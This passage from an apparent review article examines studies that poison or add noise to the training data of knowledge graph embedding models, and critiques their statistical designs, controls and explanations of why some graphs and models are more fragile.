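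| Graph | Basis for the addition | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Random, near the target | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| WN18RR | Feature similarity (cosine) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR | Influence function | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237 | Random, near the target | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| FB15k-237 | Feature similarity (cosine) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
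| FB15k-237 | Influence function | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On WN18RR, additions chosen with influence functions lower the performance of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by 0.08 or 0.09 more than random additions do. Deletions chosen the same way lower it by 0.56 to 0.60 more than random deletions. Additions do less damage because they leave the important fact in the training data, and the model can often fit both that fact and the added one. On FB15k-237, neither kind of edit has much effect, so the gap between them almost disappears. Chosen additions reduce performance by 0.03 or 0.04 more than random ones, and chosen deletions by 0.04 to 0.06 more.

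Each method tries only a tiny fraction of the possible additions, so these results don't show that the models resist false facts. Other searches can find more damaging additions. For example, *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) reports that additions using patterns such as symmetry to promote a wrong answer caused larger losses than those chosen by earlier methods.

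The addition method of Zhang and colleagues performed about as badly as random additions. Its formula for ranking candidates seems a more likely cause than its practice of scoring only a random sample of them, which Bhardwaj and colleagues blame. When they ran the method with 5% and with 20% of all candidates, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR was 0.98 both times.

CRIAGE's additions also left DistMult at 0.98 on WN18RR, which seems to contradict the large drops in performance in the original study. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues got their largest drops on facts that the model had ranked first by the narrowest margins, where a small change in score can alter the order. A random sample of first-ranked facts will include many with wide margins. The two studies also used different versions of the WordNet graph and different loss functions in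 training.

TransE on WN18RR is the only case where no method of choosing additions did more damage than a random addition near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchical relations among the targets. Suppose the target is (engine, has part, piston) and the most influential fact is (car, has part, engine). Deleting that fact removes the engine's link to the level above it. Adding the false fact (orchid, has part, engine) still places the engine one level below something else, and TransE can use this structure to predict the piston.

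The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were 15 targets with two queries each, and the published Hits@1 values imply that the correct entity still ranked first in 17 of the 30 queries after random additions and in 20 after additions based on influence functions. A difference of three queries in one training run could easily be chance. The result for the cosine measure, 25 of 30, is more suggestive, but it would need repeating on more targets.

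### Does density explain the difference between graphs?

Zhang et al. and Bhardwaj et al. attribute the larger losses on the WordNet graphs to the graphs' low density. This explanation is consistent with the deletion results in both studies and with the Harry Potter example.

YAGO3-10 fits less well with the idea that density protects predictions from edits. Its entities occur in about 17.5 training facts on average, compared with 6.9 in WN18, yet CRIAGE's additions did more damage to the narrow-margin targets on YAGO3-10, even after subtracting the loss from random additions. This may be because the margins were narrower on YAGO3-10, or because density protects better against deletions than against additions.

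WN18RR and FB15k-237 differ in other ways besides density. WN18RR contains many facts whose reverse can serve as a test question, and a prediction based on a reversed fact would be fragile even for entities with many neighbours. Bhardwaj suggests that data quality is another cause. Freebase used intermediate nodes to record relations between more than two things. FB15k leaves out these nodes and joins the links on either side into one relation. One resulting fact links the film *The Reader* to the job of sound mixer without naming the person who did it. She suspects that such incoherent facts make it harder to find evidence whose removal would affect a prediction.

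Comparing whole graphs can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare targets within one graph that differ in how many neighbours they have or in whether their reverse is in the training data.

### Limits of one-edit designs

If deleting one fact leaves a prediction's rank unchanged, other facts may support the same prediction, the model may not use the deleted fact, or the method for choosing the fact may have missed the one that mattered, as the cosine measure did on ConvE. Deleting larger sets of facts can reveal redundant evidence, but a fair comparison also requires deleting random sets of the same size.

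These designs also leave out edits beyond the target's neighbourhood, which Bhardwaj suggests studying in later work. She notes that an edit that harms one target may not harm another, so edits chosen jointly for several targets could have quite different effects from edits chosen one by one.

The published MRR covers only the target facts, so it doesn't measure changes in the model's other predictions. Targets that rank first before the edit can't improve. A false answer that rises to the top because of an edit affects the MRR only if it pushes a target down the ranking, although a new false answer may harm someone using the graph as much as a lost true one.

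The figures depend on the training procedure as well as the model. DistMult's MRR on WN18RR after deletions chosen by the cosine measure was 0.25 with one loss and 0.12 with another, although the scoring function and the graph were the same. Bhardwaj expects results to vary with the loss and the training strategy, and warns that the two benchmarks may not resemble graphs used in medicine or finance. The models in these experiments learn only from the facts in the graph. A model that also reads the names or descriptions of entities might infer Ana's citizenship from a sentence about her, so deleting a fact could affect it much less. Testing this would require a control that removes the same information from the text.

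A model that predicts "France" for everyone would still pass nearly all of these tests, because even 100 deletions remove only about 0.04% of FB15k-237's training facts.

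## Experiments that perturb the whole training graph

A graph-wide perturbation can change enough facts to disturb a broad regularity such as the French majority. Researchers retrain the model on the perturbed graph and report the relative change in MRR over the whole, unedited test set. For example, a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 is a change of −10%.

The test set includes facts that the original model ranked badly, so this design avoids the bias of selecting first-ranked targets. MRR also varies little between seeds, by about 0.3% of a typical value for most models on FB15k-237, so a 5% loss there should be distinguishable from seed noise.

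However, an experiment can change many facts without exposing a shortcut, because it also matters which facts it changes. Suppose 60% of the people in a graph are French and we delete a tenth of all facts at random. About 60% of the remaining citizenships are still French, so a model that predicts France for everyone loses no accuracy. To expose this shortcut, the experiment would have to delete mainly French citizenships.

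### Random noise during training

Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, tested random noise at levels from 1% to 64% on five graphs, with five seeds per setting. They used the embedding models DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, Keci and MuRE. QMult and Keci extend DistMult's product to larger number systems, and MuRE rescales an entity's coordinates before shifting them as TransE does.

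Their procedure corrupts a share of the examples in each training batch instead of corrupting the graph once before training. It replaces the head or the relation, so France might appear as Marc's citizenship instead of Ana's. If the procedure draws a new sample for every batch, as the description implies, then at 8% noise Ana's citizenship appears intact in about 92 of 100 passes over the data. This makes the experiment a milder test than real errors would be, because an error in a real graph would recur in every pass and the true fact it replaced would be missing from all of them.

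On four of the five graphs, nearly all models clearly lost accuracy at 32% and 64% noise. Some losses began earlier, such as those of MuRE and Keci on FB15k-237, which started at 8% noise. Noise had little or no effect on NELL-995-h100, a graph of automatically extracted facts. Small amounts raised MRR for DistMult on UMLS and for every model except MuRE on NELL-995-h100. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, keeping the model from memorising its training data. This is plausible for noise that changes from pass to pass, but it doesn't imply that permanent errors would help.

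They also inverted the labels of some examples, so that the model learned that Ana is a citizen of every entity except France. On the three larger graphs, inverting 0.1% of the examples brought MRR close to zero. Most of the difference from the milder noise comes from the number of false facts added. A single inversion on WN18RR adds more than 40,000 false facts to a graph of 87,000 facts. Percentages for different kinds of edit can be compared only after counting the facts that each edit changes.

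Training with "soft" labels may make a model less sensitive to noise. Binary cross-entropy normally uses a target of 1 for recorded facts and 0 for all others. Label smoothing uses, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, so the model becomes less certain of facts that may be wrong. Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, compared seven soft-label losses with the standard one at noise levels from 0% to 64% and found significant improvements in 41 of 48 groups of results. With seven losses tested in each group at the 5% level, chance alone would produce improvements in about 15 groups. However, the groups include graphs without added noise, and a loss that helps equally at every noise level does not make the model more robust.

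### Deletions and additions based on rules

In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) used rules learned from the graph to choose their edits. One such rule might be that a person born in a city is a citizen of that city's country. Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1.

For deletions, the method takes the 50 most reliable rules for each relation, finds the recorded facts that these rules can derive, and deletes those with the highest combined confidence. For example, it may delete (Marc, citizen of, France) but keep the fact that Marc was born in Lille. The training graph then still contains Marc's birthplace but has one fewer example of birthplace implying citizenship.

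For additions, the method takes the ten least reliable rules for each relation, replaces one relation in each rule's condition with another that often occurs with the same entities, and adds the facts that the altered rules produce. For example, it might add facts saying that people were born in the country where they studied. Some of these facts will happen to be true.

The experiments covered three families of model. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are embedding models. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector from its neighbours' vectors. RNNLogic and NCRL learn explicit rules and use them to infer missing facts. The table gives the relative change in MRR after deleting 10% of the training facts.

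| Model | FB15k-237: random | FB15k-237: rules | WN18RR: random | WN18RR: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −8.7% | −9.0% | −9.3% | −11.4% |
| DistMult | −7.6% | −9.3% | −9.7% | −14.9% |
| ComplEx | −7.3% | −7.9% | −10.7% | −13.8% |
| R-GCN | −10.8% | −9.1% | −12.1% | −18.9% |
| CompGCN | −13.5% | −9.7% | −12.7% | −18.9% |
| RNNLogic | −11.6% | −24.4% | −13.3% | −29.2% |
| NCRL | +3.6% | −15.7% | +13.9% | +2.5% |

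On FB15k-237, the embedding models did about as well after rule-based deletions as after random ones. TransE's losses under the two kinds of deletion differ by about as much as runs with different random seeds would, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs. On WN18RR, rule-based deletions gave worse results than random ones for all seven models, although NCRL's MRR rose after both. A 13.9% rise after the deletion of a tenth of the facts suggests that NCRL's results vary a lot between runs.

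The graph neural networks lost more from random deletions than the embedding models did, which makes sense because each deleted fact also removes an input to their calculations. On FB15k-237, random deletions lowered their MRR more than rule-based deletions did. This may be because a fact that a rule can derive is partly redundant, while random deletions also remove facts that nothing else implies. But rule-based deletions lowered Hits@10 more. For R-GCN, it was 40.4% after random deletions and 39.7% after rule-based ones.

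RNNLogic lost the most, as expected of a model that predicts with rules. NCRL is harder to judge because it also supplied the rules for choosing the deletions. On FB15k-237, these deletions lowered its Hits@10 from 54.1% to 48.4%. When the rules came from RNNLogic instead, NCRL's Hits@10 was 56.1%, higher than on the original graph. Averages can also hide differences within a family of models. On WN18RR, the two rule-based models kept 85% of their Hits@10 on average, the same as the embedding models, but RNNLogic kept only 69% and NCRL kept all of it.

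Zhao and colleagues also adapted the similarity methods that were so effective against single targets. They used random training facts as targets, because a graph-wide edit is not allowed to use the test facts. On WN18RR, deletions chosen by cosine similarity lowered DistMult's MRR by only 5.9%, less than random deletions did. This is probably because the method deletes the fact most similar to a target, such as its reverse, but leaves the target itself in the training graph, so the model loses little information.

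Additions produced a different pattern. This table shows the change in MRR after adding facts equal to 10% of the training graph.

| Model | FB15k-237: random | FB15k-237: rules | WN18RR: random | WN18RR: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −15.5% | −15.6% | −7.6% | −24.0% |
| DistMult | +1.1% | −6.0% | +0.7% | −37.9% |
| ComplEx | +2.1% | −4.3% | −1.9% | −25.7% |
| R-GCN | −8.0% | −8.3% | −4.2% | +0.4% |
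| CompGCN | −1.5% | −0.9% | −4.3% | −1.3% |
| RNNLogic | +0.4% | −2.1% | −5.0% | −15.2% |
| NCRL | −11.0% | −15.6% | −8.7% | −20.8% |

Random false facts barely affected DistMult and ComplEx, but with the same number of rule-based false facts on WN18RR, DistMult lost 38% of its MRR and ComplEx lost 26%. DistMult's Hits@10 fell by only 10%, so many correct answers must have dropped from the top ranks but stayed in the top ten. The rule-based facts did damage because they were coherent. When Zhao and colleagues picked the replacement relation at random, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR was 39.9%, slightly above its original 39.3%.

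TransE was unusually sensitive to additions on FB15k-237, where they lowered its performance more than deletions did. Zhao and colleagues found that TransE normally learns similar vectors for relations of the same type, such as those about films, and that much of this similarity disappeared after the additions.

### Corrupting facts by score

*When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, uses a model's own scores instead of rules to choose which facts to corrupt. It trains a model on the original graph, sorts the training facts by score, and divides them into ten equal bands. It then samples facts from one band, replaces the head, relation or tail of each at random, and retrains. Each replacement deletes one fact and adds another. The experiments corrupt 2%, 4% or 6% of the training facts on five graphs and train eight models with six seeds each. The control corrupts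 the same number of facts, sampled from the whole graph.

The table shows the average loss in MRR across the eight models when 6% of the facts are false. For each model, "worst band" is the band that lowered its MRR the most.

| Graph | Random control | Worst band | Where the damage tended to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 9.1% | 13.4% | Middle to high scores |
| UMLS | 13.5% | 15.5% | Middle to high scores |
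| FB15k-237 | 6.3% | 9.2% | Middle to high scores |
| NELL-995-h100 | 6.9% | 12.2% | Often lower scores |
| WN18RR | 13.7% | 19.4% | Often lower scores |

Over all graphs, models and budgets, the worst band did more damage than the control in 115 of 120 settings. If the bands made no difference, this would still happen in about 109 settings, because the largest of the eleven results (ten bands and one control) would belong to a band ten times out of eleven.

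The size of the gap has the same problem. The largest of ten equally noisy measurements of the same quantity lies on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. If each band's average loss has a standard error of two percentage points, the worst band will appear, on average, to do three points more damage than the control even if all bands are equally harmful. Some of the results are clearly noisy. DualE, another embedding model, lost 37.7% of its MRR on WN18RR with 2% of the facts corrupted but only 32.4% with 4%.

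Memariani and colleagues also compared each band with the control in paired t-tests over the six seeds. Ten bands, three budgets, eight models and five graphs make 1,200 tests, so about 60 would reach p < 0.05 even if there were no real differences, half of them in the harmful direction. The researchers mention no correction for the number of tests. The strictest, Bonferroni's, would require p < 0.00004. With six seeds, this means an average difference about 13 times its standard error, and even a real effect could easily fall short of that.

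The position of the significant results is better evidence than their number. False positives should be spread over all ten bands, but on the three denser graphs the significant losses cluster in the upper bands, with fewer in the very highest. The shared control doesn't explain this clustering, because an unusually mild control run could make several bands look harmful at once but wouldn't favour the upper ones. This is reasonable evidence that scores carry some information about damage on dense graphs. The pattern is less consistent on the two sparse graphs.

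It's less clear that the score itself is responsible. At the 6% budget, the experiment corrupts 60% of the facts in one band and none in the others. Different relations have different score ranges, so a band may consist largely of facts from a few relations. The experiment would then corrupt most of those relations' facts, while the random control corrupts about 6% of each relation's facts. A control with the same mix of relations as the band would separate the effect of the score from the effect of concentrating the corruption in a few relations.

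### The separation margin

*Mind The Margins* avoids comparing scores across relations. For each training fact, Memariani and colleagues take the query with the tail missing and compare the tail's score with the scores of its rivals, which are all entities that the training graph doesn't list as answers:

Sep(h, r, t) = f(h, r, t) − b(h, r)

Here b(h, r) is the 99th percentile of the rivals' scores. A positive margin means the recorded tail outscores at least 99% of its rivals. In the example below, Marc's birthplace has the higher score but the lower margin.

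| Fact | Score | 99th percentile of rivals | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, citizen of, France) | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| (Marc, born in, Lille) | 7.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

A margin of zero corresponds to different ranks on different graphs. On FB15k-237, 1% of the entities is about 145, so a tail with a margin of zero ranks only around 146th. On WN18RR, it ranks around 410th. On Nations, which has 14 entities, the 99th percentile is almost the same as the strongest rival's score.

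The experiment covers seven graphs and six models and changes 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of the training facts. It compares random edits with five ways of choosing facts by margin. Two of these, "lowest" and "highest", delete the facts with the lowest and highest margins. The other three take evenly spaced facts from the 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% ranges of the margin order. Memariani and colleagues report that deletions from these three middle ranges usually did the most damage and random deletions only rarely did. Their explanation is that the model never properly learned the facts with the lowest margins, while other facts support those with the highest. Facts in between influence the ranking but have less support.

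The published tables show only the most harmful of the six policies for each combination of graph, model and budget. There are 210 such combinations for deletions. If all policies were equally harmful, random deletion would come out as the most harmful in about 35, and the three middle ranges together in about 105. That random deletion is "rarely" the most harmful is therefore weak evidence unless we know how rarely. A fairer test would fix one policy in advance, such as the 40–60% range, and count how often it does more harm than random deletion, which would be about half the time if there were no real difference between them.

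The study made 5,082 runs for 5,082 configurations, so it appears to have run each one only once. This matters because Keci's largest loss on FB15k-237 changed erratically as more facts were deleted, from 23.7% with 6% deleted to 12.3% with 8% and 60.9% with 10%. The 60.9% loss also appears in a second version of the experiment, which selects facts by the margins of other models. Random deletion is the only policy that ignores margins, so it probably produced this loss, the largest in the table.

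Each model also had only one run on each original graph, and this run is the reference for 120 perturbed ones. If its score was unusually low, all the losses would look too small and all the gains too large. This may have happened with ComplEx on WN18RR. With 2% of the facts edited, the most harmful of the six deletions lowered its MRR by only 1.6%, while the best addition raised it by 15.1%.

The second version of the experiment tests whether margins depend on the model. It converts each model's margins to percentile ranks, because their scales differ, and averages the ranks over a set of models that excludes the one under test. The overall pattern was similar. On WN18RR, deleting 10% of the facts using these averaged ranks reduced DistMult's MRR by up to 30.6%, compared with 17.9% using its own margins. The difference comes from single runs, but it suggests that a fact's importance depends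 partly on the graph and not only on the model.

### Why additions can raise accuracy

To create additions, Memariani and colleagues keep the head and relation of a training fact and choose a new tail by its margin. Adding tails with low margins usually did the most damage, while the highest-margin tails most often gave the largest gains. DistMult gained 11.4% on CoDEx-S, a general-knowledge graph, when highest-margin additions enlarged the training data by 10%.

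They interpret this as self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. For example, if the graph lacks Ana's citizenship and the model already scores France highly, adding (Ana, citizen of, France) fills that gap.

Part of the gain may instead come from training on test facts. The procedure, as described, rejects a candidate only if it is already in the training graph or already among the additions. The held-out test facts are not in the training graph, and a good model gives many of them high scores, so some may be added. Selecting additions with other models could make this worse, since they may supply correct answers that the model under test had missed. The gains were indeed sometimes larger in that version. On NELL-995-h100, ComplEx gained 20.0% at the 10% budget, compared with 8.3% when its own margins guided the choice. Counting the test facts among the additions,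 or excluding them, would settle the question.

### Density and redundancy

Zhao et al. and Memariani et al. both use density to explain differences between graphs. In the experiments on single predictions, dense graphs had more alternative evidence for each target. But a graph-wide perturbation also removes more facts per entity from a dense graph. On average, deleting 10% of the facts removes about 23 facts per country in Nations and less than half a fact per word sense in WN18RR.

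The results in *Mind The Margins* show no clear trend with density. The table gives the median, over six models, of the largest changes in MRR at the 10% budget.

| Graph | Density | Largest loss from deletions | Largest loss from additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 284.57 | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Kinship | 205.50 | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| UMLS | 96.73 | 23.6% | 5.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 42.65 | 15.6% | 5.9% |
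| CoDEx-S | 35.93 | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 5.16 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| WN18RR | 4.54 | 19.8% | 7.0% |

The figure for Nations understates the damage, because random guessing achieves an MRR of about 0.23 there. Even without Nations, density doesn't predict the losses. UMLS is about 20 times as dense as NELL-995-h100 but lost twice as much from deletions. Additions did somewhat more damage on the two sparse graphs, but the differences are small given that each result is the worst of six single runs.

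Redundancy is a more useful explanation because it can differ from fact to fact within a graph. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues distinguish a fact's plausibility from its influence. A fact in the highest score band fits the model very well, but this may be because many other facts constrain the same vectors, in which case corrupting it changes little. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring fact may be one of only two or three about a rare entity, and corrupting it could substantially harm the model.

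This would explain why the most harmful bands differ between dense and sparse graphs. However, the comparison covers three dense graphs and two sparse ones, which also differ in subject, size and number of relations. The experiment didn't measure how much support each fact has, which Memariani and colleagues say needs a separate analysis of the graph's structure. Such an analysis could compare facts with the same score and relation but different numbers of supporting facts. If redundancy is the cause, corrupting those with less support should do more damage.

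### How real errors differ from random ones

The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) separates robustness to deliberate manipulation from robustness to the noise that graphs naturally contain. Random replacements make unusual errors, so experiments that use them may not be good evidence about natural noise, though they are often taken as such.

Replacing Lyon with a random entity in (Ana, born in, Lyon) will usually make Ana's birthplace a film, a company or a football club. A program that extracts facts from text is more likely to confuse two cities with the same name, and a vandal may enter a city that is wrong but believable.

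Real errors can also repeat. If an extraction program regularly mistakes the place where people studied for their birthplace, it creates thousands of false facts with the same error. Falsified source texts could have the same effect if several repeat one claim. A model can learn such repeated errors as a pattern, whereas random errors vary and partly cancel out.

Among these experiments, the additions that Zhao and colleagues made with altered rules most resemble repeated errors. They had a large effect on embedding models on WN18RR, where random additions did little to DistMult and ComplEx. This suggests that tests with random noise can badly underestimate the harm from systematic mistakes. The difference was much smaller on FB15k-237, and the graph neural networks showed almost none. The 2025 study of soft labels used only random noise, and Memariani and colleagues list systematic extraction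 errors as future work.

Finding the errors before training is difficult too. CRIAGE found at most 55% of the planted errors, even though each neighbourhood contained exactly one error among about five candidates. If 2% of a graph's facts are false, only about one in ten neighbourhoods of five facts contains an error. If the method flags one fact in every neighbourhood, about 5% of the flagged facts would be false, so deleting them all would remove some 18 true facts for each false one.

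Deleting doubtful facts would probably do more harm than good for most models. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, deleting 10% of FB15k-237 at random lowered DistMult's MRR by 7.6%, while adding the same number of random false facts did not lower it. An alternative is to keep doubtful facts but give them less weight in training. Kapoor and colleagues describe several methods that do this by assigning each fact a confidence score. But a systematic error may receive a high score, because other false facts of the same kind support it.

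Benchmarks can also hide the effect of systematic errors. The experiments corrupt only the training facts and evaluate the model on the original test set, but in practice the test facts usually come from the same source as the training facts and contain the same mistakes. A model that has learned to confuse places of study with birthplaces would then score higher for repeating that error, and its MRR could rise even as its predictions became less true.

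## Experiments that test which patterns a model has learned

Interpreting an edit requires knowing whether the deleted fact was a good reason for the prediction. If an experiment deletes the only good evidence for a fact, the prediction should change. A worse prediction after an edit therefore does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, and an unchanged prediction does not prove that it has learned sound patterns.

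Suppose Ana's birthplace is the only good evidence in the graph for her French citizenship, and the graph also records that she likes jazz. An experiment can delete either fact and retrain the model.

| Deleted fact | France loses first place | France stays first |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, born in, Lyon) | The model used the birthplace, as it should, though perhaps in the wrong way. | The model relies on something else, probably a shortcut. |
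| (Ana, likes, jazz) | The model used an irrelevant fact, or the change is retraining noise. | A sound model would behave like this, but so would one that follows the French majority. |

None of the four outcomes is conclusive on its own. If France drops in the ranking when we delete Ana's birthplace but not when we delete the fact about jazz, and the same happens for many people, we can rule out a model that only follows the majority. The top right case is harder to interpret in a dense graph, because Ana's employer or her place of voting may also be good evidence. Deleting reversed facts from WN18RR causes large losses in performance, which mostly belong in the top left case because a reversed fact is good evidence when the relation is symmetric.

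### Explaining predictions with rules

In 2022, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, looked for the relevant facts without using the model at all. They ran AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from a graph, on the training data for 100 seconds. They allowed only short rules of three forms, where the arrow means "if":

h(X, Y) ← r(X, Y)

h(X, Y) ← r₁(X, Z), r₂(Z, Y)

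h(X, e₁) ← r(X, e₂)

X, Y and Z stand for any entity, while e₁ and e₂ are particular ones. The positions can also be swapped, so the first form covers symmetric and inverse relations. One rule of the second form, learned from FB15k-237, is the regularity in Ana's case:

nationality(X, Y) ← born(X, Z), located(Z, Y)

The rule's confidence, the fraction of its predictions found in the graph, is 0.76. If the rule predicted 1,000 nationalities, the graph would contain 760 of them. Some of the other 240 may be true but unrecorded.

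For each target, the method finds the rules that derive it from recorded facts and picks the one with the highest confidence. It then deletes the fact that the rule used, or one at random if the rule used two. One target is the Japanese nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro. The birthplace rule derives it from her birth in Tokyo and Tokyo's location in Japan, so the method deletes one of those facts. To create an addition, it changes the fact into a senseless one, which might give a film as her birthplace.

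Betz and colleagues compared this method with the ones that Bhardwaj and colleagues had tested in their one-edit experiments. Those methods need the model's vectors or gradients. While preparing the comparison, they found that the earlier evaluation had wrongly dropped the deleted facts and every non-target test fact from the filter after the edits. Correct answers that the filter had hidden were therefore ranked against the targets again. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, this change lowered the targets' MRR from 1.00 to 0.756 without any edit or retraining. Most of the loss after random deletions on that graph therefore came from the filter change, and a smaller part came from targets that had ranked first by luck and lost that rank on retraining.

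The new comparison keeps the filter fixed and averages five runs. The table gives the targets' MRR after one deletion per target. Among the methods with full access to the model, it shows only the result of the most damaging one in each case.

| Graph | Deleted fact | ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | None (retraining only) | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| WN18RR | Random neighbour | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
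| WN18RR | Best method with full access | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.174 |
| WN18RR | Chosen by rules | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.175 |
| FB15k-237 | None (retraining only) | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.821 |
| FB15k-237 | Random neighbour | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| FB15k-237 | Best method with full access | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 |
| FB15k-237 | Chosen by rules | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.775 |

The rules did as much damage as the best other method, to within 0.01. This comparison is demanding because picking the best method for each model after seeing the results favours lucky results. For additions on WN18RR, the rules did more damage than any other method, lowering ConvE's MRR to 0.878, against 0.927 for the next best.

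The rule learner and the embedding model share only the training graph. If the model's predictions depend on the same facts that a rule needs, the rule must describe at least part of what the model has learned. That result is surprising for rules this short, and it makes the predictions easier to understand. A list of influential facts would include Sawashiro's birth in Tokyo, but the rule also explains why that fact matters.

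This doesn't show that the model computes the rule. On WN18RR, the training data contains the reverse of many targets. The rule that derives a "derivationally related form" from its reverse has a confidence of 0.92, and any competent method will find the same fact. The close agreement on this dataset is therefore mostly evidence about a single rule. On FB15k-237, the chosen deletions lowered MRR by only 0.04 to 0.06 more than random neighbours did, so the best rule explains little of why the model makes a prediction. Betz and colleagues made several deletions in succession and found that Sawashiro's nationality also follows from her residence in Tokyo and her listing as a Japanese voice actor.

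Different rules can also rely on the same fact. (Ana, born in, Lyon) supports her citizenship under the general birthplace rule, and also under a narrow rule of the third form, that people born in Lyon are French. Deleting her birthplace would damage the prediction whichever rule the model had learned. Deleting (Lyon, located in, France) should distinguish the two rules, because only the general rule uses that fact. Betz and colleagues randomly chose which of the two facts to delete and reported the results together, so we can't tell from their figures which rule a model had learned.

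### Adding support for a wrong answer

A more direct test of a pattern is to add facts that favour a wrong answer only if the model uses that pattern. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for symmetry, inversion and composition. If the target is (Ana, citizen of, France) and the wrong answer is Peru, the additions could look like this:

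| Pattern | Added facts |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Peru, citizen of, Ana) |
| Inversion | (Peru, has citizen, Ana) |
| Composition | (Ana, born in, Lima) and (Lima, located in, Peru) |

The first addition should not change a sound model's predictions, because citizenship is not symmetric, but the other two should, because they would be good evidence if they were true. A large effect therefore shows that the model uses a pattern, but whether it should use that pattern depends on the relation.

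Bhardwaj and colleagues identified inverse and composed relations by comparing the trained model's relation vectors. In TransE, for example, two relations count as inverse if their vectors sum to nearly zero, and as composing into a third if their sum is close to the third one's vector. This method finds relations that are connected in the model, whether or not they are connected in the world.

The targets were all test facts that the original model ranked in the top ten, about 1,200 to 1,400 per model on WN18RR. The study added facts for both of each target's queries, all to the same graph. DistMult's 1,315 targets therefore required up to 2,630 added facts for symmetry, equal to 3% of the training data, and twice as many for composition. The study tried three ways of choosing the wrong answer, and the table gives the lowest MRR for each pattern on WN18RR.

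| Added facts | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random, near the target | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Symmetry did by far the most damage to DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. DistMult can't avoid this, because it gives a fact and its reverse the same score. ComplEx and ConvE can tell the two directions apart, so their drops in performance probably reflect the data. Much of WN18RR consists of facts with symmetric relations, and for those relations a false reversed fact is good evidence for the wrong answer. The published figures pool all relations, but a breakdown by relation would show whether ComplEx and ConvE also make the mistake of applying symmetry to relations that aren't symmetric.

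On FB15k-237, symmetry again lowered MRR the most, from 0.61 to 0.46 for DistMult. Inversion and composition had almost the same effect as random additions. ComplEx's MRR was 0.53 with inversion, 0.55 with composition and 0.54 with random facts near the target.

The weak results for inversion are little evidence about the models, because neither graph contained much inversion to learn. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large comparison of embedding models, searched both for inverse relations with a confidence of at least 97% and found none, since the graphs' builders had removed them. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the test on WN18, which still has its inverse relations. Random additions left ComplEx's MRR at 0.99, while additions based on inversion lowered it to 0.84, a larger drop than symmetry caused. The gap between random and inversion additions was therefore 0.15,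 compared with only 0.04 on WN18RR. This difference is good evidence that ComplEx learned inversion from the training data. DistMult and ConvE showed no such effect on WN18, where the gap was only 0.01.

Adding the composition facts to WN18RR raised TransE's MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to TransE's sensitivity to composition, a pattern WN18RR lacks, and found that the wrong answers moved up too. But composition can't be the whole explanation, because one version of the symmetry additions raised TransE's MRR to 0.57. TransE originally ranked only 3% of these targets first, probably because its steps for symmetric relations are close to zero. Thousands of added facts may have lengthened those steps, which would help the targets regardless of the pattern.

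### Rules drawn from influential facts

The CRIAGE study reverses the approach of Betz and colleagues by deriving rules from the model. For each prediction on YAGO3-10, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the fact with the largest estimated influence and looked for a second fact that connects it to the target's head. They kept the two-step patterns that appeared more than 90% of the time around the targets of a given relation.

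Some of these patterns are good reasons for a prediction. For both DistMult and ConvE, the method found the patterns that a child of a person's spouse is also that person's child, and that a place inside a second place is also inside whatever contains the second. Other patterns are more doubtful. In one found for DistMult, a player was born where their club is located, which is often wrong for professional players. In one found for ConvE, a place in one country is also in that country's neighbours, which would put Lyon in Spain as well as France.

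An earlier method extracts rules directly from DistMult's relation vectors, and CRIAGE recovered all four of the rules listed for that method. This agreement is encouraging, but there are no such rules to compare with when CRIAGE is applied to ConvE. CRIAGE also searches only for influential facts that share the target's tail, so it can't find a rule that depends on the head alone. It doesn't delete the connecting fact, so the first half of each rule only describes the graph around the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

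### Test graphs with known rules

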